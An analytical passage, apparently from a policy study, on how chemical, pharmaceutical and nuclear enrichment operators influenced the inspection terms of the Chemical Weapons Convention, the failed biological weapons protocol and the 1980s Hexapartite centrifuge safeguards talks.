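The Chemical Manufacturers Association could offer governments expert advice, plants for trial inspections and political support. It could also keep its members informed, but it could not make them agree. In April 1997, Virgil Waggoner, vice chairman of Sterling Chemicals, signed a letter from the association's board that urged the Senate to approve the treaty. The next day, Sterling's president wrote to the committee that it was "not acceptable" to give foreign inspectors almost unlimited access to process data. He put the cost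 of preparing for and completing one inspection at $200,000 to $300,000 or more.

The association also could not speak for companies outside it, many of which did not know that the treaty would affect them. In early 1993 the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency invited 2,400 companies that dealt in the listed chemicals to seminars in five cities, and only 110 took part. The government needed a complete register of the companies with duties under the treaty but did not have one at that point.

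These limits did less harm than they might have because governments would enforce compliance by law, so the association did not have to secure its members' compliance itself. Governments needed the association mainly to help devise rules that would work in a real plant and to build enough support to get the treaty through the Senate. Associations could be stricter with one another. Cal Dooley, speaking for the International Council of Chemical Associations at the convention's annual conference in 2016, said that support for the convention was a condition of membership (*ICCA and the Chemical Weapons Convention*). But the council's members are associations, so the condition does not bind individual companies directly.

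### Thresholds, caps and exclusions

Most of the relief the treaty gives industry comes from thresholds. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with low to moderate commercial use, including thiodiglycol and other direct ingredients of weapons. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in large volumes, including phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War. A further class covers most other organic chemicals. The Office of Technology Assessment sets out the rules as follows, with all quantities per year.

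| Class | Declaration | Routine inspection | Notice and longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg of BZ, a hallucinogen; 100 kg of other toxic chemicals; 1 tonne of ingredients | 10 kg; 1 tonne; 10 tonnes | 48 hours; 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours; 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours; 24 hours |

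The declaration rules for Schedule 2 cover companies that make, process or consume the chemicals, while the rules for the other two classes exclude companies that only use them. Schedule 2 sites must have a facility agreement unless the government and the OPCW agree that one is not needed. Agreements are optional for sites in the other two classes. A small company that makes valuable but unlisted chemicals therefore has no automatic right to an agreement, even if it has more secrets to protect than a large producer of a common ingredient.

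No site in any of the three classes can receive more than two routine inspections a year. For Schedule 3 and other organic chemicals there is also a national cap. If a country declares N such sites, the number of inspections it can receive in a year is at most

min(3 + 0.05N, 20).

A country with 40 sites can receive up to five inspections a year, or one for every eight sites. The limit rises with the number of sites until it reaches its maximum of 20 inspections at 340 sites. American officials expected about 100 Schedule 3 facilities and about 1,800 companies with other organic chemicals. If each company had one site, the formula would allow 98 inspections a year without that maximum. With it, the country can receive only 20, about one for every 95 sites. If inspectors chose sites at random and used the full quota every year, a site would have roughly a one-in-five chance of being inspected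 at least once in 20 years.

The cap on annual inspections helps countries with large, fragmented industries most, and no company needs a special exemption to benefit from it. It gives far less relief where an industry has few sites. Under the same formula, a country with only five sites could receive three inspections a year, so each site would expect a visit about every 20 months.

The treaty also leaves out sites that make only hydrocarbons, an exclusion meant for oil refineries, and sites that make only explosives, which other regulations already covered. By 1997 the exempt activities also included making plastics and synthetic fibres, refining crude oil that contains sulphur, and producing chemicals by biological processes, as breweries do. Some of these exemptions were in the treaty text, and the treaty's members were due to approve the rest in May 1997. Several oil companies had seats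 on the association's board through their chemical businesses, but the exemptions cover whole industries, including companies with no connection to the association.

Estimates of the burden on American industry fell sharply between 1993 and 1997. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment published rough estimates of 200 to 300 American plants above the Schedule 2 threshold, about 1,000 for Schedule 3 and at least 10,000 for other organic chemicals. In April 1997 Senator Joe Biden, who supported the treaty, gave figures of fewer than 35, about 100 and up to 1,800 for the same categories. Part of the fall may come from better counting or from counting companies instead of plants. Later decisions about exemptions probably account for some of it too, because in 1993 it was still unclear whether plastics makers would have to report.

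### The fonofos exemption

Schedule 2 exempts a few commercial chemicals by name, including the insecticide fonofos. The OPCW's *Science for Diplomats Annex on Chemicals* (2019) explains that some entries define a whole chemical family by a general formula. One covers chemicals in which a phosphorus atom is bonded to a single methyl, ethyl or propyl group and to no other carbon. Nerve agents such as sarin have this kind of bond, so the entry covers many of their possible ingredients. Without the exemption, it would also cover fonofos, which has an ethyl group on its phosphorus atom.

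The American company Stauffer Chemical developed fonofos and sold it as Dyfonate. Britain's ICI bought Stauffer in 1987, while governments were still negotiating the treaty. There appears to be no public record of who asked for the exemption or why governments agreed to it. The lists of chemicals were open to bargaining until late in the talks. The Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (June 1992) listed the position of some chemicals on the schedules among the few matters without final consensus.

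The exemption was worth having because, without it, a company that made more than a tonne a year would have had to declare the product, and one that made more than 10 tonnes could have expected inspections. After a transition period, the treaty also banned trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with countries that had not joined, so a listed insecticide would have lost some export markets.

Negotiators may have exempted fonofos because it is a finished insecticide and they thought it a poor starting point for a nerve agent. Dimethyl methylphosphonate, a flame retardant in the same family, received no exemption, but it is a known ingredient of sarin. The wording also protects any producer of fonofos, not just ICI. ICI was probably still the only significant producer in 1992, since fonofos was a branded insecticide. If so, the exemption applied to one firm in practice, but that is not evidence that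 ICI or Stauffer lobbied for it.

### The Senate in 1997

The United States signed the treaty in January 1993, but the Senate did not vote on it until April 1997. The Chemical Manufacturers Association campaigned hard for approval. About 40 executives, including those of Dow, DuPont, Monsanto and Exxon's chemical business, signed its board's letter. Webber told senators that the association had helped draft the inspection rules, and that only some 200 facilities, most of them belonging to its members, would have to both submit reports and accept inspections.

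Opponents argued that the association represented big business. Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, had told the committee a week earlier that large companies cope well with regulation and that the burden keeps smaller competitors out. This objection is serious because it would explain why large companies accepted inspections even if they didn't care about arms control. But a third of the association's members had annual sales below $100 million. The Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members were typically small, also supported the treaty. For most companies, the paperwork was a three-page form.

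Both sides wanted the support of small business. During a Senate debate, opponents of the treaty had counted the National Federation of Independent Business on their side. Its vice president, Dan Danner, told the *Wall Street Journal* that this was "100% incorrect" and that the federation now believed the treaty would not affect its members. The White House group reprinted his statement in *Business backs the CWC*. The word "now" suggests that the federation had earlier expected some effect, but the statement does not show that it ever formally opposed the treaty. Kevin Kearns's United States Business and Industrial Council, which represented more than 1,000 mostly family-owned companies, did oppose it. Kearns told the committee that the federation's view was irrelevant because its members were largely luncheonettes, insurance agencies and other very small businesses.

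Two companies worried about treaty duties that they almost certainly did not have. Wayne Spears, who owned a company with 1,100 employees that made plastic pipe fittings, testified that he would not go ahead with a planned expansion while the treaty's effects were uncertain. He did not know what he would have to report. Biden said afterwards that the company would not face routine inspections. An executive of Ultramar Diamond Shamrock, an oil refiner, wrote that reporting could cost $500,000 a year at its three refineries, and he listed seven substances it would have to declare, including chlorine, ammonia and sulphuric acid. None of the seven is on a schedule, and none is organic.

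Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a Texas company with about 200 employees, had a better case. Dixie made speciality chemicals in small batches, and it would have to declare its site even though it made nothing on the schedules. Johnson said that once an inspector had watched one of its reactors, the company could never get the secrets of that process back. He argued that large producers of common chemicals risked less because their methods were already published or available under licence. An association can easily hide this difference between its members, since the most influential ones may not be those with the most to lose.

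Biden took Johnson's concern seriously but said an inspection was unlikely. Reinsch said that companies like Dixie would not be inspected for at least three years, and promised help with a facility agreement. Johnson also asked whether the treaty's members could raise the cap of 20. Biden wrote to him in May that they could in theory, but that the United States would strongly oppose it.

The association also had a commercial argument. According to *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, the American rules for carrying out the treaty, members had to stop trading in Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members after 28 April 2000. The United States had insisted on such penalties under Presidents Reagan and Bush, and its own companies would suffer from them if the Senate rejected the treaty. The size of the loss was disputed. Webber first spoke of up to $600 million a year in exports, then of at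 most $227 million, and at the hearing of $500 million to $600 million in imports and exports together. Even $600 million in exports would have been only 1 percent of the industry's roughly $60 billion. Webber said he was more afraid of wider barriers, since Germany had already announced restrictions on trade with non-members.

The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect. Companies' first declarations were due 30 days after that, but Congress did not pass the law that made them compulsory until October 1998. The law also allows the president to refuse an inspection that could threaten national security, bars samples from leaving the country for analysis, and requires officials to get a warrant if an owner refuses entry.

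Bailey had warned the committee that other countries would copy any American ground for refusing inspectors. She was speaking of warrants, but her warning applies even more to the president's power to refuse an inspection on national security grounds, which requires no judge's approval. None of these restrictions favours a particular chemical company, but the president's power could weaken the regime more than any exemption the industry obtained.

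### Did fragmentation make agreement easier?

Fragmentation arguably weakened the companies' bargaining position. Sterling, Dixie, Ultramar and Spears all objected, but none was large enough to matter to the regime. If Dixie had refused every inspector, the OPCW would have lost access to one of about 1,900 American sites. With so many companies involved, negotiators also had good reason to write general rules instead of making separate deals.

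The end of the Cold War is a stronger explanation for why governments reached agreement at all. The Soviet Union rejected the American draft of 1984 because its inspections were too intrusive and would affect peaceful economic activity. In August 1987 it accepted challenge inspections without a right of refusal. Bernauer attributes the wider change among the socialist countries mainly to developments inside them and calls it a major step forward after years of deadlock. Moss likewise gives Soviet political change more weight than the general wish for a compromise. The American association formally decided to work for the treaty only two months after the Soviet concession, so the industry may have acted partly because a treaty had become more likely.

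The effect of the Canberra conference is hard to isolate for the same reason. As it ended, the American and Soviet foreign ministers were signing an agreement in Wyoming to exchange data on their chemical weapons and inspect each other's sites. President Bush then announced proposals for eliminating stockpiles. Hawke (1989), then Australia's prime minister, counted three advances within a week, including the conference and, most recently, Bush's announcement.

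The association first backed a ban in 1978, before the Soviet change, so concern about public image better explains why the industry began to support one. That concern has little to do with the number of companies, since a famous company in a concentrated industry would probably have feared bad publicity at least as much.

Trade penalties came too late to explain that early support, since they would hurt only countries that stayed out of a finished treaty. But they help explain why the association worked so hard in 1997. The association also saw a possible gain. Carpenter had told the Senate committee that an effective treaty might lead to looser export controls on the industry's products.

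Governments needed someone to negotiate with, and fragmentation alone would not have provided that. Executives from ten large companies led the American association's work on the treaty, and its members owned most of the country's capacity for basic chemicals. Mancur Olson's theory would predict roughly this arrangement, in which a few large companies pay for work that benefits thousands of others. The thousands of plants helped in a different way, because no single company was indispensable and the burden of inspection was easy to spread. The American drug companies' association also backed this treaty but was much less willing to accept inspections for biological weapons, so having many firms is not enough to win an industry's consent.

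## The failed biological weapons protocol and the drug companies

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. From 1995 to 2001 the convention's members negotiated a protocol, a supplementary treaty that would have created an inspectorate. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and some critics blamed the American drug industry.

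Companies mattered to the talks because earlier violators had used civilian work as cover. The Soviet Union and Iraq both did so, according to *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (2004), which the Washington research institute CSIS wrote with experts from the drug and biotechnology industries. Defectors described a Soviet programme of more than 65,000 people at over 50 facilities, but a weapons programme can be far smaller. Tucker (1998) estimates in *Strengthening the BWC* that a 50-litre fermenter could produce a deadly arsenal within weeks. Vaccine makers and breweries use similar equipment.

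### Declarations and visits

The negotiators met in Geneva under a Hungarian diplomat, Tibor Tóth. By late 1998 their working draft had about 3,200 passages in brackets, which marked disagreements. In March 2001 Tóth replaced it with a compromise text. Rosenberg's *Allergic Reaction* explains the main provisions of that text. Rosenberg chaired the Federation of American Scientists' working group on biological weapons and strongly supported the protocol.

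Under the draft protocol, each government would have declared the sites most useful to a weapons maker. Inspectors would have made "transparency visits", a mild form of routine inspection, to declared sites chosen at random. They could also have made "clarification visits" to settle questions about a declaration, including whether it omitted a site. Challenge inspections, which the draft called investigations, would have followed an accusation that a state had broken the convention.

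Random visits would have been rare. In January 1998 Sweden proposed 50 a year worldwide, ten for each of five regions. If Western countries had declared 200 sites in total, each site would have been visited about once every 20 years on average. Developing countries preferred to allocate visits by each region's number of declared sites, which would have sent most of them to the West.

### An industry with secrets that can be copied

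The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA) represented the large research-based drug companies. Its 100 or so members reportedly developed over 90 percent of the new medicines used around the world. The average member's share would have been about 1 percent, though the largest companies undoubtedly contributed much more. The biotechnology association had far more members, many of them small.

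But a company's share of new medicines differed from its share of the sites relevant to the protocol. Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, put the number of such sites in the United States "in the thousands, if not the tens of thousands" in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). A company with 20 sites out of 5,000 would have held 0.4 percent of them, so by that measure no drug company was pivotal.

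The value of their secrets at each site set drug companies apart. Tucker reports that the DNA sequences in the engineered microbe that makes human insulin were valued at more than $1 billion. Staff at a chemical plant can often protect its secrets by covering a screen and controlling samples. In a biological plant, even the layout or the nutrients may be secret, as Mahley told Congress in testimony published as Washington File's *Ambassador Mahley Gives Status Report on BWC Compliance Protocol* (2000).

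Samples were an even greater worry. At the same hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Government Reform's *The Biological Weapon Convention* (2001), Commerce Department official Roger Majak said sampling was out of the question because an inspector who took a microbe could grow it in large quantities. As with an AI model, a thief can copy and use a production strain without knowing how its owner made it.

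Biological facilities are also harder than chemical plants to check without samples. At a chemical plant, inspectors can compare what goes in with what comes out, but this doesn't work when the material is alive and multiplying. Daley cites biotechnology as an example of the combination that Vaynman and Volpe consider hardest to control.

### What PhRMA would accept

PhRMA's executive committee endorsed the convention's aims in May 1996, but the association wanted inspectors on site only after an accusation, and only if three-quarters of the protocol's governing council approved the visit. It also wanted the inspected company to have the final say on what was secret. Under the chemical treaty, a visit goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. In a council of 40, 11 members could have prevented a biological inspection under PhRMA's rule by withholding approval, while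 stopping a chemical inspection takes 30 votes.

The industry accepted challenge inspections, the more hostile kind, but refused the friendlier random visits. PhRMA assumed that nobody would ever find probable cause against a legitimate company, so its members did not expect to receive a challenge inspection. Random visits would mostly have gone to innocent companies. PhRMA argued that these visits were unlikely to catch or deter anyone, would cost money, and could expose secrets or damage a company's reputation.

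Other life-science business groups opposed routine visits for similar reasons. According to the journalist Seachrist, they argued that an offender would have enough notice to flush the equipment with bleach. They also complained that an American discussion paper did not promise that clarification visits would replace random ones, so companies might have to accept both.

The bleach argument is convincing if visits are meant to find a weapon, but supporters wanted visits to make cheating harder, which they could do without ever catching a cheat. Rosenberg cites Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director of the CIA, who thought that a government would ideally hide its programme in a commercial plant. If it had to declare the plant and might receive inspectors there, it would probably move the work to a secret site and lose the cover of legitimate business.

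By August 2000 PhRMA and the Federation of American Scientists had come to agree on some points. Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues (2000) wrote *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* on behalf of committees from both organisations. Both supported annual declarations and challenge inspections, though they disagreed on some details. They also wanted American law to let a plant's managers rather than government officials decide what inspectors could see. They still disagreed about all other visits.

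| Provision | When it would apply | PhRMA's position |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Every year, for the most relevant sites | Accepted |
| Transparency visit | After random selection of a declared site | Opposed |
| Clarification visit | When a question about a declaration remained open | Opposed |
| Challenge inspection | After an accusation, with the council's approval | Accepted, with a three-quarters vote |

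### What the companies got

For the first three years of the talks, the American government could not agree on a position. The Defense, Energy and Commerce departments opposed random visits, while the National Security Council, the president's security staff, wanted more intrusive inspections. PhRMA's representatives met the council's staff in September 1997 and insisted that the government settle on a policy that would protect them.

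The White House announced its policy on the protocol in January 1998. The policy ruled out random visits, as PhRMA wanted, but proposed compulsory clarification visits and a simple majority for challenge inspections. Officials had not consulted PhRMA while drafting it, and the association criticised it. Tucker contrasted this lack of consultation with the chemical industry association's long involvement in the chemical weapons treaty. He warned that the poor relationship between the White House and PhRMA could derail the protocol in the Senate.

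Tóth's 2001 text gave the industry considerable protection. According to Rosenberg, it exempted most drug plants from declaration, banned sampling on all visits except challenge inspections, and gave the host country control over access. Negotiators also weakened the stated purpose of random visits, from confirming that declarations were accurate to increasing confidence in their consistency. That year the American government went further and opposed declaring any production plants except those that made vaccines.

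These concessions covered whole classes of sites, and none appears to have been made for a single firm. The industry did not get everything it wanted, since the random visits remained in the text despite American opposition.

Most European governments wanted these visits, as did Australia, Canada, New Zealand and South Africa. Japan sided with the United States. Rosenberg reports that European drug and biotechnology companies helped their governments form policies that supported the protocol, even though many belonged to the same multinationals as companies in America. If so, the value of their secrets cannot explain the difference between European and American companies, because a multinational has much the same secrets on both sides of the Atlantic. Better relations with governments might explain it. But Rosenberg does not name the companies, and some may have seen no need to object in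 Europe if they expected Washington to object for them.

### Trial visits

Several countries tested the proposed visits. Rosenberg counts 12 trials reported to the negotiators by governments other than the United States. Half of these trials involved more than one country or foreign observers. All 12 reports concluded that visits not prompted by an accusation would strengthen the convention and that companies could protect their confidential information.

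The agreement is impressive, but American allies ran most of the trials, and most of those allies already favoured such visits. A trial at a cooperative plant is also a poor test of whether inspectors would find a hidden weapons programme, though it can show whether staff can protect a secret.

American experience was less encouraging. In February 1994, Russian officials visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana under an arrangement for mutual visits among Russia, Britain and the United States. The State Department handled the visit badly, and drug companies became warier of foreign inspectors. The Defense Department held a trial visit at an American vaccine plant in October 1995. Susan Koch, a department official, told the House subcommittee only that the visit had underscored the "unique challenges" of such technology. A 1999 law required the government to hold more trial visits, including some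 at companies, but CSIS found that neither the Clinton nor the Bush administration had complied by late 2004.

The best evidence from American companies came from the chemical treaty. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, questioned seven firms that had been inspected. All seven were satisfied that they had protected their secrets, and none reported bad publicity. The inspections cost them between about $6,000 and $107,000, well below what Sterling Chemicals had predicted in 1997. These results are reassuring about cost and reputation, but they don't show whether the same precautions would protect secrets contained in a living organism.

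### Did the companies sink the protocol?

Mahley announced the American decision in Geneva on 25 July 2001. Some of his reasons resembled PhRMA's arguments. He said that inspectors might infer a company's market and profits from its plant's capacity, and that a company that used its right to hide things might attract suspicion. False accusations could cause commercial damage before anyone refuted them.

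The industry may also have contributed to the draft's weaknesses. Mahley complained that governments would declare an almost random selection of sites and that inspectors would visit only some of those. The text was so narrow partly because American negotiators had demanded exemptions for biodefence laboratories and for industry. A stronger draft might have been easier to defend in Washington. The companies could also have made ratification difficult, since the chemical association's support had been crucial in the Senate in 1997.

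However, the US government rejected much more than the companies had opposed. PhRMA accepted declarations and challenge inspections, but Mahley said that the United States could not support the text "even with changes". The United States later offered its own package of measures. According to the Arms Control Association's comparison with the draft, the package included no international body to collect declarations, make visits or carry out challenge inspections. If trade secrets had been the main obstacle, the government could have asked for the limits that PhRMA had already proposed.

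The government's view of the commercial risk had also changed quickly. In September 2000 Mahley told Congress that the effect on American sites "should be manageable" and was confident that companies could protect their secrets by the time a protocol took effect. Ten months later he called the risks unacceptable. By then Tóth had produced a text that met many American demands, and George W. Bush had become president. The change of administration seems to explain the reversal better than any new threat to the drug companies.

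American officials had strong reasons of their own to oppose the protocol. The United States had the largest biodefence programme in the world, and Mahley argued that detailed declarations would show an enemy where its defences were weak. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that American defence researchers had developed a small bomb designed to disperse biological agents. According to CSIS, the government said the bomb was only for defensive research. Even so, officials would probably not have welcomed foreign inspectors to such a project.

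US officials also doubted that inspections would work. *US Jeopardises BWC Protocol* (Rissanen 2001) reports testimony by Owen Sheaks, a State Department official, that violators could clean up or conceal the evidence before inspectors arrived. In July, Mahley went further and said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce reliable information. On that view, no compromise with industry could have saved the protocol.

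Export controls were a third obstacle. Several developing countries wanted to end the controls on biological equipment coordinated by the Australia Group, an informal club of exporting countries. Mahley called the issue a "lightning rod" in *U.S. Negotiator Testifies on Biological Weapons Convention* (2001) and refused to weaken the controls in exchange for a protocol. Rosenberg considered the concern a false alarm because the final text contained only guidelines on trade.

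The companies probably helped to weaken the draft, but the government would most likely have rejected it even without them. Rosenberg accuses officials of encouraging the industry's criticism and using it as a "shield" for concerns they preferred not to discuss. PhRMA declined to testify at the hearing in September 2000, though an industry that was driving the decision might have been expected to take the opportunity.

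### Why the chemical treaty was easier to support

PhRMA had backed the Chemical Weapons Convention a few years earlier because that treaty posed much less risk to its members. Companies make most drugs by chemical processes, so the treaty covered many of their plants as producers of ordinary organic chemicals. But the national cap on inspections made a routine inspection of any one plant unlikely. The treaty also exempted production by biological processes, so drug companies could support it without opening their most sensitive fermentation plants to routine inspection.

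Industry also had more to lose from refusing the chemical treaty than from refusing the biological protocol. Countries that stayed out of the chemical treaty faced trade penalties, but negotiators could not easily attach the same penalties to the protocol. Mahley explained that every country eligible to join the protocol already belonged to the 1972 convention, which requires members to avoid hampering one another's economic development. Because that convention had already banned biological weapons, a company could oppose the protocol without appearing to oppose the ban.

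### Market share and valuable secrets

Drug companies' fear of inspections had little to do with their market share. A site's expected loss from leaks in a year is roughly

v × p × L

where v is the number of visits it receives in a year, p is the chance that a visit leaks its main secret, and L is the value of that secret. Suppose that a site receives one visit every 20 years and that one visit in 1,000 causes a leak. For a strain worth $1 billion, the expected loss is $50,000 a year. For a chemical process worth $10 million, it is $500. The leak rate is invented, but the ratio between the two losses would be the same at any rate.

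Small companies can have just as much to fear, as Dixie Chemical did under the chemical treaty. A young biotechnology company may depend on a single strain and so have a strong motive to keep inspectors out, but its refusal would barely reduce the coverage of a regime with thousands of sites. Even the largest drug companies needed the government to object for them.

Concentration may still have helped PhRMA to organise, since a few large companies could pay for its work and agree on a position. But the chemical association had the same advantage and campaigned for inspections. The value and vulnerability of biological secrets, and the government's failure to involve PhRMA early, better explain why the two industries differed. The comparison is imperfect because the treaties also differed in their penalties and in how well inspections were likely to work.

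### After the rejection

In December 2001 the United States called for an end to the negotiating group's mandate, which effectively stopped the talks. Members agreed a year later to hold annual meetings on narrower subjects, such as national laws and the security of dangerous microbes.

Some people in the industry thought governments had given up too soon. In 2004, 14 experts working with CSIS, who spoke for themselves and not for PhRMA, designed a five-day trial inspection. Inspectors would tour a plant, read its records, interview staff and take one sample of the final product. Companies could black out unrelated secrets in the documents. The experts found 16 similarities with the U.S. Food and Drug Administration's inspections of drug plants. They expected the trial to be more burdensome only because the team would be larger and the visit possibly longer, although a domestic regulator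 is easier to trust than a team of foreigners.

One of them was Will Carpenter, who had led the chemical association's work on the chemical weapons treaty. He rated the difficulty of monitoring nuclear weapons at 1, chemical weapons at 10 to 100 and biological weapons at 100 to 1,000, but still joined the group in calling for trials.

In 2022 the convention's members set up a working group to consider compliance, verification and other subjects. Daley noted in August 2026 that the convention still had no standing international verification regime.

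## Uranium enrichment: inspection terms agreed among a handful of operators

Governments guard the secrets of uranium enrichment plants at least as closely as drug companies guard theirs, but there are far fewer enrichment plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites, work it calls safeguards. At the end of 1983 it had four enrichment plants under inspection in countries without nuclear weapons, against 147 power reactors, according to *Progress in safeguards* by Tempus, who ran the agency's inspections. Between 1980 and 1983, six governments and two inspectorates agreed among themselves how inspectors would enter such plants. Arms control has no closer precedent for inspecting a concentrated industry with closely held technology.

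### Why inspectors wanted to see the machines

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and weapons need about 90. A gas centrifuge spins uranium in gaseous form so fast that the lighter uranium-235 partly separates from the rest. One machine achieves very little, so operators connect many into a cascade, in parallel to handle more gas and in series to raise the enrichment.

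The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. The IAEA explained in a 1985 guide to its inspections that an operator could switch to bomb material by rearranging the pipes so that fewer centrifuges worked in parallel and more in series, or by passing the same gas through the plant repeatedly. Inspectors who only weighed and sampled the cylinders outside might miss this if the operator used undeclared uranium and restored the pipes before the inspectors returned.

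A large enrichment plant would need only a small part of its centrifuges to make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. Boyer (2014), in *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, calculates that producing weapons-grade uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the amount the IAEA associates with one bomb, takes about 5,400 units of separative work, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Starting from uranium already enriched to 3.5 percent, it takes only about 2,000. A plant with a capacity of 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year, or a million units, could therefore make that amount from 3.5 percent uranium in a month with 2.4 percent of its capacity.

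But a visitor to the hall can also see how the centrifuges work, which could help a competitor or a country that wants a bomb. Operators therefore kept inspectors out. In an interview in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a former IAEA official recalls that the operator refused to let inspectors into the plant at Almelo in the Netherlands. He says inspectors could give no assurance about diversion or higher enrichment from outside the plant.

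### Six governments and two inspectorates

Walker (2017), in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, used documents released by the American, British and German governments to reconstruct the talks. Disagreements among governments and inspectorates, especially over access to sensitive areas, had delayed a common approach for more than a decade. The IAEA wrote in 1980 that it still had no experience inspecting enrichment plants.

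That November, the United States, Japan, Australia, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up the Hexapartite Safeguards Project with the IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate. All six countries had centrifuge technology. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands shared an operator, Urenco, which they had established under the 1970 Treaty of Almelo.

Menzel, who led the American delegation, writes in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* that the project aimed for credible inspections, protection of sensitive information and a small burden on operators. The inspectorates cared most about confirming that nobody was making highly enriched uranium. Governments wanted the same assurance about other countries' plants while protecting the secrets of their own. *Views on International Safeguards at Uranium Enrichment Plant*, by Menzel, Boright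 and Brenner, had already set out an American position that tried to meet both goals.

West Germany and Japan disagreed with the United States about whether inspectors should look for undeclared material and activities. The participants never resolved that dispute, but they agreed on what inspectors would do at a centrifuge plant, and each government could accept those terms for its own reasons.

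Operators' staff helped to draw up the options. Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981) studied a planned American plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, for the project's team on access, in *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*. Several of them worked for the nuclear division of Union Carbide, a contractor at the government's enrichment plant in Oak Ridge. The group considered 290 combinations of instruments, methods and purposes, found 84 feasible, and reduced these to ten sample strategies. Under one approach they examined, the inspector would have stayed outside while plant staff carried sealed instruments through the cascade hall.

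A small group of Union Carbide employees judged which measures were feasible, after consulting experts at three national laboratories. This gave the contractor considerable influence over the options that other governments saw, although the paper offered those options only as an example and warned that some might be unworkable.

It helped that the group was small. The Americans had given the other participants a full description of the Portsmouth plant, which they could hardly have done at a conference open to every government. There were also few plants to accommodate, and every participating government would be subject to the rules at home. Even so, the participants needed two and a half years to agree.

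### Limited-frequency unannounced access

In early 1983 the project recommended "limited-frequency unannounced access" to the cascade halls. The IAEA's guide and Boyer's lecture give the main terms.

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Number of visits | 4 to 12 a year for plants with a capacity of up to 1,000 tonnes of separative work |
| Notice | Random dates; access within two hours of a request |
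| Observation | Comparison of the cascades and pipes with drawings, photographs or other records |
| Measurement | Radiation readings, and gas samples at certain points |
| Seals | On certain valves and pipe joints |
| Secrets | Protected by procedures negotiated in advance |

Inspectors could use "some or all" of these methods, depending on the plant's technical features. The project also recommended a go/no-go test of enrichment in the cascade hall, according to *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*. The test gives a yes or no answer instead of an exact reading, so inspectors learn what they need to know but little about how well the machines perform.

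The number of visits depended on how long an operator would need to rearrange the cascade and then produce enough material for a bomb. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose inspectors make n visits on random days of the year, the misuse lasts d days, and any visit during that time would reveal it. The chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − d/365)ⁿ.

If the misuse takes 30 days, 12 visits give a 64 percent chance of catching it, while four visits give only 29 percent. If the plant is harder to convert, so that the misuse takes 90 days, four visits give a 68 percent chance. An operator with such a plant could therefore ask for fewer visits without weakening the regime.

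The unannounced visits to the cascade hall added little to the total inspection burden. The IAEA's example for one plant required 116 inspector-days a year, of which the annual stocktaking took 50, ordinary inspections 54 and the unannounced visits only 12. The alternative was to keep inspectors out of the hall and surround it with seals and surveillance equipment. The IAEA described this as complex, costly and intrusive, so operators had good reason to prefer a few short visits.

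### Who could have blocked the terms?

A single plant can make enough material for a bomb, so a regime that leaves out even one plant has a serious gap. In the earlier formula for a pivotal firm, the required coverage T is close to 100 percent, so even a small operator could block the regime unless its government could compel it to take part.

Governments had the power to open enrichment halls to inspectors. The American government owned the Portsmouth plant, and Urenco existed because of a treaty. Private companies held part of Urenco through its German partner, Uranit, which in the 1970s belonged to the chemical company Hoechst and two energy groups, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*. But centrifuge designs were state secrets, so private owners could not decide alone who saw them. An operator could turn an inspector away at the gate, as happened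 at Almelo, but it probably could not have kept the hall closed once its government had agreed to open it.

Walker attributes the delays to governments and inspectorates. Documents from government archives may understate what operators said in private, but there is no clear sign that any operator vetoed the terms.

Urenco's three governments came closer to having a veto. They tried to agree on a joint position before dealing with the others, and in the project's first year they sometimes failed completely. By late 1981 relations were so bad that Britain and West Germany feared the Dutch government would carry out its threat to agree separate terms for the Almelo plant. Shared ownership let each partner delay the others, but the Dutch could avoid such delays by making their own terms, because the plant was on their territory.

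Walker concedes that the partnership arguably slowed the talks, but he thinks that, on balance, multinational ownership and the access terms together did more to limit the spread of nuclear weapons than a separate Dutch deal would have.

Urenco's partners can still restrain one another. In 2026 Britain asked the company to support its military enrichment programme, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026). The panel thinks the other partners are unlikely to approve, and that this is probably a more serious obstacle than the safeguards condition in the Treaty of Almelo.

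The governments also wanted the project to succeed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty already obliged its members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, so the dispute was about how inspectors would work. The United States and Britain, which had nuclear weapons and no such obligation, promised to adopt the same approach for their centrifuge plants. In the biological weapons talks, by contrast, the most powerful government rejected the whole inspection system. The enrichment case is good evidence that a few plant owners and their governments can settle detailed terms once the governments want inspections, but much weaker evidence about how private companies could sway an undecided government.

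### From a common model to individual plants

The project produced a model, which governments and the IAEA then had to turn into a "facility attachment" for each plant, much like the chemical treaty's facility agreements. The IAEA opened talks with several governments after the 1983 recommendation, but two years later it was still negotiating and had no practical experience of the new visits. Trust between the United States and the IAEA was still fragile in the mid-1980s, when they worked on the attachment for Portsmouth.

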